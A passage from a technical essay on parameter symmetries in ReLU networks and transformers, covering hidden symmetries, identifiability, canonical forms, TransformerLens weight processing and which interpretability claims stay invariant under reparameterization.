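for every number t. With t = 2, an input of 5 gives 3 − 0 + 2 = 5. With t = 100, it gives 0 − 95 + 100 = 5. Rescaling a neuron does not move the point where it switches on, and reordering only changes its position in the layer, so different values of t lie on different orbits. This is a hidden symmetry. Both neurons are necessary, because a single ReLU neuron cannot compute x on the whole line.

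Someone reading the weights with t = 2 could correctly report that the first neuron detects x > 2. But this isn't a fact about the function, which is a straight line with no special point at 2 or anywhere else.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proved that this identity is the only source of hidden symmetry in one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, apart from neurons that one can delete or merge. It can also reverse the sides on which neurons are active. These two networks compute the same function of x₁ and x₂:

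ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6

ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10

For instance, both networks output −6 at x₁ = x₂ = 0. Reversing one neuron changes the output by a linear function of the inputs. Here the three changes cancel, up to a constant, because the input weights (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) add up to zero. Each neuron switches at the same place in both networks but is active on opposite sides, so knowing where a neuron switches is not always enough to know what it detects.

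For networks with one output, Ramakrishnan gives three conditions that exclude hidden symmetries. First, every output weight must be nonzero. Second, no two neurons may have input weights and biases that are multiples of each other. Third, when each neuron's input weights are multiplied by its output weight, no selection of the resulting vectors may add up to zero, even after flipping the signs of some of them. The weights that violate these conditions occupy zero volume in weight space.

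The pair of networks above is also a counterexample to a uniqueness lemma in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, by Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), because the first network satisfies the lemma's conditions. The paper's broader conclusion, that networks without hidden symmetries exist when no hidden layer is narrower than the input, does not depend on the lemma alone, since a more general theorem from 2026 covers the same architectures.

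### Reading weights from boundaries

That theorem builds on a method that Rolnick and Kording published in 2020 for recovering weights from a ReLU network's outputs. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear in each one. Crossing from one region to another switches a neuron on or off, which usually changes the slope of the output, so the boundaries carry information about the neurons.

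A first-layer neuron switches along a straight line (with more than two inputs, a flat surface), whose position gives the neuron's input weights and bias up to a common factor. The boundary of a second-layer neuron can bend where it crosses the boundary of a first-layer neuron. Consider

g(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(y) − 2ReLU(x) − 1).

The second-layer neuron switches along the line y = 1 when x is negative and along y = 1 + 2x when x is positive. The bend at x = 0 shows where the first-layer neuron ReLU(x) switches on, and the change in slope gives the ratio of the two weights into the second layer, −2 to 1. The bend also shows which neuron is in the earlier layer, because a neuron's boundary bends only where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

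The method needs every boundary to be visible in the output. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, state this as the Linear Region Assumption: the regions where the function is linear must be exactly the regions where the set of active neurons stays the same. In the example, the assumption fails. The neuron ReLU(y) switches at y = 0, but the second-layer neuron is off there, so the output is zero on both sides and shows no boundary. The switching point can therefore move. For any s greater than −1,

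ReLU(ReLU(y + s) − 2ReLU(x) − 1 − s)

is the same function. A claim that the first-layer neuron detects y > 0 could just as well say y > −7 or y > 0.9.

The moving kink in the function x depends on an exact cancellation, so a small change to the output weights would destroy it. The freedom in g survives any sufficiently small change to the weights, because the second-layer neuron is still off where ReLU(y) switches. This freedom therefore occurs in a set of weights with positive volume, so random weights can have it. Removing spare neurons would not eliminate it either, because g needs both first-layer neurons. Grillo and Montúfar prove that this kind of freedom can persist throughout an open set of weights, even when no smaller version of the architecture computes the same functions.

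The same architecture can also have weights without hidden symmetries. Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that such weights exist in networks whose layers never get wider from input to output, if the input and all hidden layers have width at least two. They compared these weights only with other generic weights, meaning weights that avoid special coincidences. Grillo and Montúfar compare them with all weights and allow layers to get wider, but still require the input and every hidden layer to have width at least two. They show that every such architecture has an open set of identifiable weights, which does not imply that most of its weight settings are identifiable.

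### Counting what the function can register

Functional dimension provides a test for continuous hidden symmetries at a particular weight setting. The test uses a matrix of derivatives, calculated on a finite set of inputs, with one row for each output on each input and one column for each weight. The rank of this matrix is the number of independent ways in which small weight changes can alter those outputs. The functional dimension at that weight setting is the highest rank over all finite sets of inputs.

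Zhao and colleagues note that the functional dimension can differ even within one fibre. The networks ReLU(x) + ReLU(x) and 2ReLU(x) + 0·ReLU(−x) both compute 2ReLU(x). In the first, small weight changes can alter only the slope for positive x, so the functional dimension is 1. In the second, changing the zero output weight also creates a response to negative x, so the functional dimension is 2.

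A ReLU network's functional dimension is at most the number of parameters minus hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one rescaling that does not affect the output. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) cites Grillo and Montúfar's proof that architectures with input and hidden widths of at least two reach this limit for some weights.

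In the network g, a hidden symmetry lowers the functional dimension. With all its biases and an output weight, g has 11 parameters and 3 hidden neurons, which leaves 8 dimensions after the rescalings. Its functional dimension is 7 because the freedom to move the switching point of ReLU(y) removes another. If both weights into the second-layer neuron were positive, as in ReLU(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) − 1), each first-layer boundary would be visible somewhere and the functional dimension would be 8. A functional dimension below the limit therefore reveals a continuous symmetry beyond rescaling, but it does not reveal discrete ones such as the reversal in Ramakrishnan's example.

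Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick estimated functional dimension for networks with random starting weights. Networks without hidden symmetries became more common as the input and the layers got wider, and less common as the networks got deeper. Neurons that are never active illustrate both trends. A second-layer neuron receives only positive numbers and zeros, so if its input weights and bias are all negative, it is never active and its output weights can take any value. If each sign is equally likely, this happens with probability 1/8 for a neuron with two inputs and 1/2,048 for one with ten. Extra layers add neurons that this can happen to. The experiments only covered networks before training, and training could make hidden symmetries more or less common.

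### Attention and whole transformers

For attention, the known list comes close to complete. Tran, Guérand and colleagues state a theorem, which they credit to a 2025 paper, about two multi-head attention layers with the same number of heads and the same head width. If the layers give the same output for every sequence of token vectors, of any length, then the weights differ only by an exchange of heads and a change of basis in each query-key and value-output pair. The theorem has two conditions:

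- Every query, key, value and output matrix has full rank.
- No two heads in the same layer have the same product of query and key matrices.

The second condition is necessary because two heads with the same query-key product attend to the same positions with the same weights. Only the sum of their value-output products affects the output, so moving part of one product into the other leaves the output unchanged. The first condition excludes cases like ab = 0, where a product does not determine its factors up to a change of basis. Both exceptions have zero volume, so the known group is maximal.

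No theorem of this form can hold for ReLU networks with two or more hidden layers. Tran, Guérand and colleagues describe the general case as open, but the neurons with only negative incoming weights and biases are a counterexample. Their output weights can change without affecting the network's output, and such neurons occur in a set of parameters with positive volume, so the theorem can't exclude them as an exceptional set of zero volume.

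The attention theorem covers only a single layer without biases or rotary positions. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) says that identifiability is still an open problem for deep networks of ordinary softmax attention, even without neuron layers. It adds that skip connections, such as the residual stream, make networks less identifiable. For example, if a block writes nothing to the stream, the network is in effect one layer shallower. For a model like GPT-2, the table therefore lists the known symmetries, but there is no proof that it is complete.

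GPT-2's neurons allow a version of the moving kink. As Shahverdi and colleagues point out, GELU also satisfies GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so a pair of GELU neurons can pass a value through unchanged, whatever the point t at which their inputs cross zero. Multiplying the pair's input weights and biases by any positive number and dividing its output weights by the same number also leaves the result unchanged, although this doesn't hold for a single GELU neuron.

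There is some evidence that training produces such pairs. Shahverdi and colleagues trained small networks to classify or reproduce CIFAR-10 colour images, and rewarded them for treating mirror images consistently. In the GELU network that reproduced images, many first-layer neurons had a partner with opposite input weights. Such pairs help copy an image because the two neurons together can bypass the nonlinearity.

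A second measurement supports this explanation. The researchers fitted a linear map to predict a layer's response to a mirrored input from its response to the original. In the GELU network, the median relative error was 0.40 just after the first nonlinearity but only 0.11 after the next weight matrix, where the outputs of a pair can cancel. In a tanh network, which has no such identity, the errors were 0.029 and 0.022. The networks were small, and copying images favours bypassing the nonlinearity, so the result does not show how common such pairs are in language models. It does show that training can approach an exception even when the exceptions have zero volume.

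### Exact agreement and near agreement

The theorems apply to networks whose outputs match exactly, usually on all inputs. In 2023, Bona-Pellissier and others gave conditions under which agreement on part of the input space is enough for ReLU networks, but that part has to contain the information that identifies the neurons, and a dataset may not contain it. If a neuron switches only at inputs far from the data, the outputs on the data don't determine where it switches, which is an example of data-dependent degeneracy.

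Even with every possible input available, weights close to an exception can be hard to tell apart. For example, the two input weights in tanh(x) + tanh(1.01x) differ, so the network meets all of Sussmann's conditions, and the only equivalent settings are its eight reorderings and sign flips. Removing the second neuron and doubling the output weight of the first gives 2tanh(x). This changes the output by tanh(1.01x) − tanh(x), which is less than 0.005 in size for every x. By the theorem, the two networks compute different functions, but any comparison of outputs that tolerates an error of 0.01 would fail to distinguish the two-neuron network from the one-neuron network.

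## Stating an explanation that no symmetry can change

Reordering neurons or changing the basis inside an attention head alters the weights but not the network's function, so a claim about how the network works should hold before and after such a change. An analyst can state the claim using only invariants, describe a canonical form (one representative that a fixed rule picks from each orbit), or say "there is a basis in which ..." and let that basis change along with the weights.

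A value-output pair small enough to work by hand shows what goes wrong otherwise. Take a head with two value coordinates in a residual stream of width two. Writing each matrix as a list of rows, let

W_V = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and W_O = [[1, 0], [0, 1]].

On an input (x₁, x₂), value coordinate 1 is 2x₁ and value coordinate 2 is x₂. An analyst might report that value coordinate 1 reads only input 1. Now change the basis with G = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]:

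GW_V = [[2, 1], [0, 1]] and W_O G⁻¹ = [[1, −1], [0, 1]].

Value coordinate 1 is now 2x₁ + x₂, so the claim is false. But the head's output is unchanged, because its first coordinate is (2x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = 2x₁ and its second is x₂. The product W_O W_V is [[2, 0], [0, 1]] in both settings of the weights. "The head doubles input 1 and copies input 2" describes this product, so it holds for every invertible G.

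### Using only invariants

Invariants are the safest quantities to report or compare. In attention, the obvious invariants are the products of paired matrices. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* represents a head by its query-key and value-output products instead of by the separate matrices. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) also characterizes heads through these two products, by analogy with physical theories that have fewer observable quantities than parameters.

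These products don't depend on the basis inside the head, but their entries depend on the basis of the residual stream. Rotating the stream by Q turns a head's product M into QMQᵀ. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns [[2, 0], [0, 1]] into [[1.5, 0.5], [0.5, 1.5]], so "the head doubles input 1" no longer describes the entries.

The singular values stay the same. The singular value decomposition (SVD) of M is UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are perpendicular unit directions in the input, and the columns of U are perpendicular unit directions in the output. The diagonal entries of Σ are the singular values, each of which is the factor by which M stretches the corresponding column of V. Both matrices above have singular values 2 and 1.

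Singular values leave out a lot, however. The matrix [[0, 2], [1, 0]] also has singular values 2 and 1, but it sends input 2 to output 1 and input 1 to output 2. Eigenvalues, which rotation also preserves, distinguish this matrix from the original product, because they are √2 and −√2 here but 2 and 1 for the original. It is harder to find enough invariants to decide whether two networks are equivalent.

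For a ReLU neuron, the usual invariant is the length of its input weight vector times the length of its output weight vector. If a neuron has input weights (3, 4), bias −5 and a single output weight of 2, this norm product is 5 × 2 = 10, and rescaling can't change it. But the norm product doesn't determine what the neuron detects. The product of the signed weights doesn't fully determine it either, since that product is 1 for both ReLU(x) and −ReLU(−x), which respond to opposite sides of zero. A complete description of the neuron must include its input direction, (0.6, 0.8); its bias divided by the input norm, −1; and its output weight multiplied by the input norm, 10.

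An invariant can also be the same for nearly every network, so it can't explain anything specific to one. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, splits the query-key product into a symmetric and an antisymmetric part. For almost all query and key matrices, the symmetric part is hyperbolic, meaning it has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues and the rest are zero. A head of width 64 on a stream of width 768 has 64 positive, 64 negative and 640 zero eigenvalues. A head with random weights has the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence of anything the head learned. O'Desky also defines a rotation-invariant profile of the product that varies between heads. The profiles of trained heads cluster near those of rank-one matrices, which respond to a single query direction paired with a single key direction.

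Rotary positions (RoPE) cause a different problem. The plain product W_QᵀW_K is still invariant, but it describes scores only at distance zero, where a token attends to itself. Consider one pair of coordinates, with queries (q₁, q₂) and keys (k₁, k₂), which RoPE turns through a relative angle φ. Its contribution to the score is

cos φ (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂) + sin φ (q₂k₁ − q₁k₂).

If we double q₁ and halve k₁, the first bracket does not change, so neither does the plain product. The second bracket becomes ½q₂k₁ − 2q₁k₂, so attention changes at other distances. Two heads can therefore have the same plain product and behave differently. A full description of the query-key weights must include both brackets for every pair of coordinates, which comes to 128 matrices for a head of width 128.

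The alternative is a separate query-key product for every distance between tokens. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View*, a post about tracing circuits with the singular vectors of query-key products, argues that position-specific matrices complicate both the code and the interpretation. It aims to keep one fixed matrix even when the model has biases and rotary position embeddings.

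Rosario Freytes (2026), in *Architecture Before the Formula*, argues that no factorization or standard of equivalence is privileged apart from the question under study. An analyst who wants to know what a head computes can discard the factors and keep only their products, together with the biases and the RoPE correction. Predicting what further training would do requires the factors themselves, because factors with the same product can have different gradients, as *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out for queries and keys.

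An explanation that is invariant under the symmetries the analyst has listed can still change under others. For example, reordering and rescaling neurons don't change the input at which a ReLU neuron switches on. But ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t computes x for every t, so a hidden symmetry can move that point without changing the function.

### Fixing a canonical form

Sometimes an analyst needs actual matrices to plot or run software on. A canonical form provides these by choosing one setting from each orbit.

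For ReLU neurons, the rule has to fix both scale and order. One way to fix the scale is to give every neuron an input weight vector of length 1, which turns the neuron above into 10 ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 1). Another is to make each neuron's input and output norms equal. For this neuron, both norms are then √10, or about 3.16, and the input weights are about (1.90, 2.53). The first input weight is 3 in the original neuron, 0.6 under the first rule and about 1.90 under the second, so anyone who quotes a weight from a canonical form should also state the rule.

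Once the scale is fixed, sorting the neurons by norm product determines their order unless two products are equal. In ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both products are 1, so a second rule is needed, such as putting the neuron with the positive input weight first.

For attention, the SVD M = UΣVᵀ provides the rule W_O = U and W_V = ΣVᵀ, with only the nonzero singular values kept. In the 2×2 example, the original and changed weights have the same product, so the rule gives W_O = I and W_V = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] for both. The claim about value coordinate 1 holds again when stated as "the value coordinate with the largest singular value reads only input 1".

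One can also split the singular values evenly, putting √Σ into each factor. This balances the pair just as equal norms balance a ReLU neuron, and it gives the smallest sum of squared weights on the orbit. In the example, the squared entries of W_V and W_O add up to 7 before the change of basis, 9 after it, and 6 in the balanced form. The minimum is always twice the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values, here 2 + 1 = 3. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread uses this relation in training. Its penalty on complicated heads depends on the nuclear norms of their two products. Computing those norms takes a lot of computation, and penalizing the squared weights of the factors is a substitute that takes little.

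The SVD does not fix signs, because flipping the signs of a row of W_V and the matching column of W_O gives another valid decomposition. A head of width 64 therefore has 2⁶⁴ sign patterns. A rule such as "make the largest-magnitude entry of each output direction positive" picks one of them, but the choice depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. A small change in the weights can also flip a sign when the two largest entries have opposite signs and nearly equal magnitudes.

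### Ties and near-ties

When singular values are tied, the SVD form does not determine a basis, even up to sign. If the product is the identity matrix, for example, both singular values are 1, and for any rotation R, the factors W_V = R and W_O = Rᵀ multiply to the identity and satisfy every condition of the SVD form. Depending on R, value coordinate 1 can read only input 1 or read both inputs equally.

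François and Ravera (2026) note in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* that when m singular values are equal, a basis computed from token vectors can still be rotated or reflected within the corresponding m-dimensional space. They suggest either restricting the method to matrices without equal singular values or accepting the remaining freedom as a symmetry.

Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Compare

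M₁ = [[1.01, 0], [0, 1]] and M₂ = [[1.005, 0.005], [0.005, 1.005]].

Each entry of M₁ differs from the corresponding entry of M₂ by 0.005, and on any input the two outputs differ by at most about 0.7% of the input's length. Both matrices have singular values 1.01 and 1. For M₁, the leading direction is (1, 0), so value coordinate 1 depends only on input 1. For M₂, it is (0.71, 0.71), so value coordinate 1 depends equally on both inputs. This small change to the head rotates the basis by 45 degrees.

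A better rule for signs or ordering would not prevent this, because the directions themselves have turned. How far they can turn depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between the singular values. A real head must have small gaps, because the 64 singular values of a head of width 64 all lie between zero and the largest one. Neighbouring values therefore differ on average by at most 1/63 of the largest, or 1.6%.

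When several singular values are close, an explanation should describe the subspace their singular vectors span rather than the individual directions within it. If a head has singular values 5, 1.01 and 1, the first direction is well determined, and so is the plane spanned by the other two. Any claim about a single direction in that plane needs a reason from outside the SVD.

Sorted neurons can also jump abruptly, since a small change in either of two neurons with norm products of 1.00 and 0.99 can swap their positions in the order. This is less harmful because each neuron keeps its weights and only its position changes.

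### Saying "there is a basis"

When an explanation needs a basis that no fixed rule would pick, the analyst can make the basis part of the claim and say how it changes. In the 2×2 example, the claim "value coordinate 1 reads only input 1" becomes "there is a direction in the value space along which the head reads only input 1". In the original weights, that direction is coordinate 1. After the change of basis, it is coordinate 1 minus coordinate 2, because (2x₁ + x₂) − x₂ = 2x₁. In general, if the change of basis multiplies the value vectors by G, a direction written as a row r becomes rG⁻¹. Here, (1, 0)G⁻¹ = (1, −1).

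A claim that there is a basis with a given property can be empty. Every invertible 2×2 value matrix has a direction that reads only input 1, so the claim that a head has one is true for nearly every head of this size. The claim "there is a basis in which each value coordinate reads one input and writes only to the output with the same number" is stronger, because it holds exactly when the product W_O W_V is diagonal, and most products are not. A good way to check whether a claim about a basis has content is to look for an equivalent statement about invariants.

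Even the simpler claim is informative in a larger model. A head of width 64 on a stream of width 768 can read only the directions in a 64-dimensional subspace. A random direction has on average 1/12 of its squared length in that subspace, so a chosen direction would be unlikely to lie entirely inside it by chance.

"Input 1" is still a coordinate of the residual stream, so rotating the stream would change it. Naming directions by their meaning avoids this. For example, if two tokens have embeddings e_a and e_b, then e_aᵀW_QᵀW_K e_b stays the same under any rotation, because W_Q and W_K rotate together with the embeddings.

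The same approach works with directions found by other methods. Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread uses sparse autoencoders to explain why a head attended where it did. These are networks trained to express each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. If the receiving position contains direction f_i with strength a_i and the source position contains f_j with strength b_j, that pair adds a_i b_j f_iᵀW_QᵀW_K f_j to the score. Rotating the stream leaves this term unchanged as long as the list of directions rotates too, so the explanation consists of the weights together with the list. According to the note, the plain version of this calculation does not quite hold for rotary position embeddings, where the linear maps depend on position.

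A direction that makes an explanation shorter may not be a separate step in the computation. Rosario Freytes distinguishes an intermediate state that is part of the process from a factorization that is only algebraically possible. For example, an attention head's value vector is a state of the network, but its coordinates along singular directions or autoencoder features are the analyst's description of that state.

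### What TransformerLens does to the weights

Many interpretability researchers load language models through TransformerLens, an open-source library that can rewrite a model's weights before researchers analyze them. Its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* documents five operations, and the library's notes, *further comments*, derive most of them. Together, these operations bring the weights partway to a canonical form.

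1. **Folding the normalization.** The library multiplies LayerNorm's gains into the weights that read the normalized vector, as the rotation of the stream also requires. It moves the offsets β into the next bias, so a following layer Wx + b gets the bias b + Wβ. Before this step, one could double a gain and halve the weights that read that coordinate.
2. **Centring.** Because LayerNorm discards the all-ones direction, the library removes that component from the reading weights, as part of folding, and from everything that writes to the stream, as a separate step. Shifts along the all-ones direction in a reading matrix are a further exact symmetry of LayerNorm networks, with one dimension for each row.
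3. **Centring the unembedding.** Adding the same vector to every token's row of the unembedding raises all token scores equally, and softmax ignores this. The library subtracts the average row. The scores change, but the predicted probabilities do not.
4. **Folding the value biases.** The library moves the constants that the value biases contribute into the output bias and sets the value biases to zero.
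5. **Refactoring attention.** The library replaces each pair of matrices with factors from an SVD. It splits the singular values evenly between queries and keys, but puts all of them into the value matrix. The output matrix then preserves length, so a head's averaged value vector is as long as the vector that the head writes. The documentation calls this step experimental, and it is off by default.

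| Step | Freedom it removes | Related freedom it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Folding the normalization | Trading gains against reading weights, and offsets against biases | Rotation of the stream |
| Centring reading and writing weights | Shifts along the all-ones direction | Rotations that keep the all-ones direction |
| Centring the unembedding | One vector added to every token's row | None of this kind |
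| Folding the value biases | Moving constants between value and output biases | Shifts of the key bias |
| Refactoring attention | Most changes of basis inside a head | Signs, tied singular values, shifts of the key bias |

None of the processing steps fixes the order of neurons or heads, the scale of ReLU neurons or SwiGLU channels, or the rotation of the residual stream. Two equivalent networks can therefore still have different weights after processing.

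The key bias also interferes with the refactoring. To include biases, the library treats them as weights from an extra input that always equals 1 and applies the SVD to the enlarged query-key product. In a model without rotary positions, the key bias can take any value without affecting attention, but it changes this enlarged product. Two equivalent settings that differ only in their key biases can therefore produce different refactored query and key matrices. Setting the key bias to zero first would prevent this.

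The steps also depend on the architecture. Centring the stream is valid for LayerNorm but not for RMSNorm, which keeps the all-ones component. An older version of the TransformerLens source code refuses to refactor a model with rotary positions, because its query-key matrix depends on where the two tokens are. Code from May 2026 skips several steps when their conditions fail, as TransformerLens warns the user:

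- It does not fold or centre the stream in OLMo 2, which normalizes the output of a layer and not its input.
- It does not fold the normalization in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only some of their neuron layers.
- It does not centre the unembedding if the model caps its token scores smoothly before softmax, because adding a constant then has an effect.

It also advises users to load models in reduced numerical precision without processing, since steps that are exact on paper can introduce rounding errors.

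A published weight may therefore depend on the version of TransformerLens used. Up to version 2, the standard loading function folded and centred by default. Version 3.0 introduced a loading method that keeps the original weights unless the user asks for processing. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists the settings that restore the old behaviour, which turn on every step except the refactoring of attention. Two analysts who load GPT-2 with different versions can correctly report different values for the same matrix entry. A report on individual weights should give the version and the settings.

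### Common claims, symmetry by symmetry

The table shows which kinds of claim stay true under each symmetry. "The speech neuron" is a ReLU neuron that an analyst has identified by the words it responds to, such as "called" and "shouted", rather than by its number. "Trading gains" means multiplying a normalization gain by a constant and dividing the weights that read that coordinate by the same constant. The rotation column applies when the gains have been folded into the weights that read them.

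| Claim | Reordering neurons | Rescaling a ReLU neuron | Changing basis in a head | Rotating the stream | Trading gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 5 responds to speech words | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The speech neuron's weight from stream coordinate 3 is 0.8 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Setting that weight to zero harms predictions near speech words | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
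| The speech neuron's input weights have a cosine of 0.6 with the embedding of "called" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The speech neuron's norm product is 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Query coordinate 7 is large on verbs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Entry (3, 5) of a head's value-output product is 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The largest singular value of that product is 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
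| The head attends from verbs to their subjects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Folding the gains removes the symmetry in the last column, so a claim about folded weights doesn't need to be invariant under it. A head's number, like a neuron's, can change under a symmetry because heads can be reordered. Analysts can check an entry for their own model by applying a random symmetry to the weights and seeing whether the claim changes.

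Claims about the effect of zeroing a single weight hold under more symmetries than claims about the weight's size. Zero times any constant is zero, so deleting a weight has the same effect before and after rescaling. The rules that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found for single weights are of this kind, but they don't hold after a rotation of the residual stream, which spreads each weight over many coordinates. Their meaning therefore depends on whether training has made the existing axes special.

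The cosine between a neuron's input vector and an embedding does not change under positive rescaling or rotation, because rescaling changes a vector's length but not its direction, and rotation turns both vectors together. Trading scale between normalization gains and the weights that read them does change the cosine, because dividing only the weights that read one coordinate turns the neuron's input vector but not the embedding. For a tanh neuron, a sign flip turns a cosine of 0.6 into −0.6, so only the absolute value is invariant. The same applies to the up weights of a SwiGLU channel, but not to its gate weights. In a LayerNorm network, the analyst must also centre both vectors, because shifts along the all-ones direction would otherwise change the angle between them.

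Attention rules are the most robust claims in the table if they describe where a head attends. A rule about the scores themselves needs more care, because in a model without rotary positions, changing the key bias adds the same constant to every score for a given receiving position. The claim "the verb gives its subject a score 3 higher than its object" is therefore invariant, but "the verb gives its subject a score of 5" is not.

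When its constant ε is zero, RMSNorm permits an overall change of scale that multiplies all neurons' norm products and all singular values of the value-output products by the same factor. Their ratios do not change, so it is safer to say that one head's largest singular value is twice another's than to say that it is 2.

### Rewriting the transformer in invariants

François and Ravera propose building the invariants into the network, so the arbitrary coordinates never appear. They borrow the idea from gauge theories in physics, which describe one situation with many equivalent sets of variables. Their proposal has one part for the token vectors and one for the weights.

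They replace the token vectors' coordinates with inner products. If X is the matrix with one token vector per row, then XXᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of tokens and stays the same when all the vectors rotate together. A small learned function computes each attention score from the inner product of the two tokens and the squared length of each. The head then averages the token vectors, with no value or output matrix. Their alternative is to keep vectors but express them in a basis computed from the SVD of X. That basis has the ambiguities described above, and because it comes from the tokens in the current sequence, coordinate 1 can mean something different in every text.

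For the weights, they suggest three methods:

- Train the usual matrices, but regularly replace them with a standard representative of their orbit.
- Train the products W_QᵀW_K and W_O W_V directly.
- Train the usual matrices, but remove the part of each update that only moves along the orbit.

The paper lists only rotations and reflections as query-key symmetries, on the grounds that other matrices would change the inner product. This is too narrow for standard attention without rotary position embeddings, where Zhao and colleagues list every invertible matrix as a symmetry.

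Each part of the proposal has a drawback. A head's product can have rank no higher than the head's width, and an unrestricted update would exceed this limit and make the network a different kind of model. One can restore the limit after each update by keeping only the largest singular values, or enforce it by writing the product as AB, where A and B are narrow matrices. But A and B have the same freedom to change basis as the matrices they replace.

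Storing the products also takes more memory. In GPT-2 small, a value-output pair has 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, while its product has 768² = 589,824 entries. Storing both products for all 144 heads would take about 170 million numbers, more than the model's 124.4 million parameters. Removing the redundant part of each update avoids this but requires extra computation at every step. It also replaces one arbitrary convention with another, because it requires choosing how to measure distance between weights, and that choice affects how the network learns.

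The token inner products can also take more memory than the vectors themselves. For a sequence of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 small's vectors contain 786,432 numbers and XXᵀ contains 1,048,576. At 100,000 tokens, they would contain 76.8 million and 10 billion. François and Ravera mention compression and recomputation as ways to reduce memory use, but compressing XXᵀ into two factors brings back vectors in an arbitrary basis.

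The restriction to inner products also limits what attention can learn. An ordinary head can learn a direction that represents "verb" and give weight to tokens along it. In the proposed design, no learned direction enters the scores, so a head can use only the lengths of token vectors and their similarity to one another. The two authors acknowledge that adding ordinary learned matrices would generally break the symmetry again, and they present the design as a prototype, not a replacement for standard attention. They report no experiments and leave several measurements for future work, including training time, memory use, sensitivity to the random starting weights, and whether the resulting attention patterns are easier to interpret.

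## Deciding whether the trained coordinates mean anything

The main objection to describing a network only by its invariants is that the coordinates of a trained network can contain information that its function does not. Penalties on large weights, the starting point and the rule for updating the weights all make training more likely to reach some members of an orbit than others. If training picked among them at random, discarding the coordinates would lose nothing.

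Some of the information in the trained coordinates concerns only the history of training, such as the size of the initial weights. But training may have aligned the stored axes with separate steps of the computation. A description in those axes would then be short, and a change of basis would make it longer without making it more accurate. Axes that the architecture or training makes special are called a privileged basis.

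### Weight decay balances norms

Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of squared weights to the training loss. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input weights have length a and its output weights have length b. Rescaling by c changes these to ac and b/c. The outputs stay the same, so only the penalty depends on c, through

a²c² + b²/c².

The derivative with respect to c² is a² − b²/c⁴, which is zero when c² = b/a. Both terms then equal ab, so both lengths are √(ab) and the penalty is 2ab. This is the only minimum, because the penalty grows without limit as c approaches zero or infinity. For the neuron from the previous section, with input weights (3, 4) and output weight 2, balancing lowers the penalty from 29 to 20.

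The result depends on which parameters the penalty covers. If it also covers that neuron's bias of −5, then a is √(3² + 4² + 5²), or about 7.07. At the new minimum, the input weights have length 2.66 and the output weight is 3.76.

Weight decay does not select a particular rotation, because rotations leave the sum of squared weights unchanged. In an attention head without biases or rotary positions, it pushes the query and key matrices towards satisfying W_Q W_Qᵀ = W_K W_Kᵀ. Rotating both matrices together preserves this equality. For a head of width 64, the condition fixes 2,080 of the 4,096 dimensions of query-key freedom and leaves the 2,016 dimensions of rotation free.

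Other penalties do single out axes. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) have the same sum of squares, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 1 and 1.41. Training for few nonzero weights, as in the sparse models that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied, has a similar effect, because a rotation would make the zero weights nonzero.

### What the starting point leaves behind

Without weight decay, the starting weights can determine the balance. The cleanest case is gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the weights move continuously down the slope of the loss L. Let w be a neuron's input weights and bias, and v its output weights. Rescaling does not change L, so the derivative of L(cw, v/c) at c = 1 is zero:

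w · ∂L/∂w − v · ∂L/∂v = 0

Under gradient flow, w changes at the rate −∂L/∂w and v at the rate −∂L/∂v. The difference |w|² − |v|² therefore changes at the rate −2(w·∂L/∂w − v·∂L/∂v), which is zero, so it keeps its initial value throughout training.

Suppose the input and output weight norms of a neuron without a bias must reach a product of 10. If the squared input norm minus the squared output norm starts at 21, the norms end at 5 and 2, because 25 − 4 = 21. If the difference starts at 0, both norms end at √10. The two neurons can compute the same function, so saying that the first has strong input weights and a weak output weight would describe only its initialization.

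Actual training preserves the difference |w|² − |v|² only approximately. A gradient step of size η changes it by η²(|∂L/∂w|² − |∂L/∂v|²). Under gradient flow, weight decay of strength λ multiplies it by e^(−2λt) after time t, so the influence of the initial weights on it fades.

Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, show that independent conserved quantities always give independent symmetries, but the reverse can fail. Their example is the linear network UVᵀx, where U and V are 2×2 matrices. Replacing U with UA and V with VA⁻ᵀ leaves the network's output unchanged for any invertible 2×2 matrix A, which gives four independent directions of symmetry. Gradient flow conserves only three independent quantities, the distinct entries of UᵀU − VᵀV, because the rotational symmetry adds none.

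The starting weights determine which rotation the network ends up with, because gradient flow from a rotated start follows a rotated path. But if the starting weights are independent normal draws with equal variance, every rotation of them is equally likely, so plain gradient descent gives the axes of a residual stream no special role.

### Adam favours the stored axes

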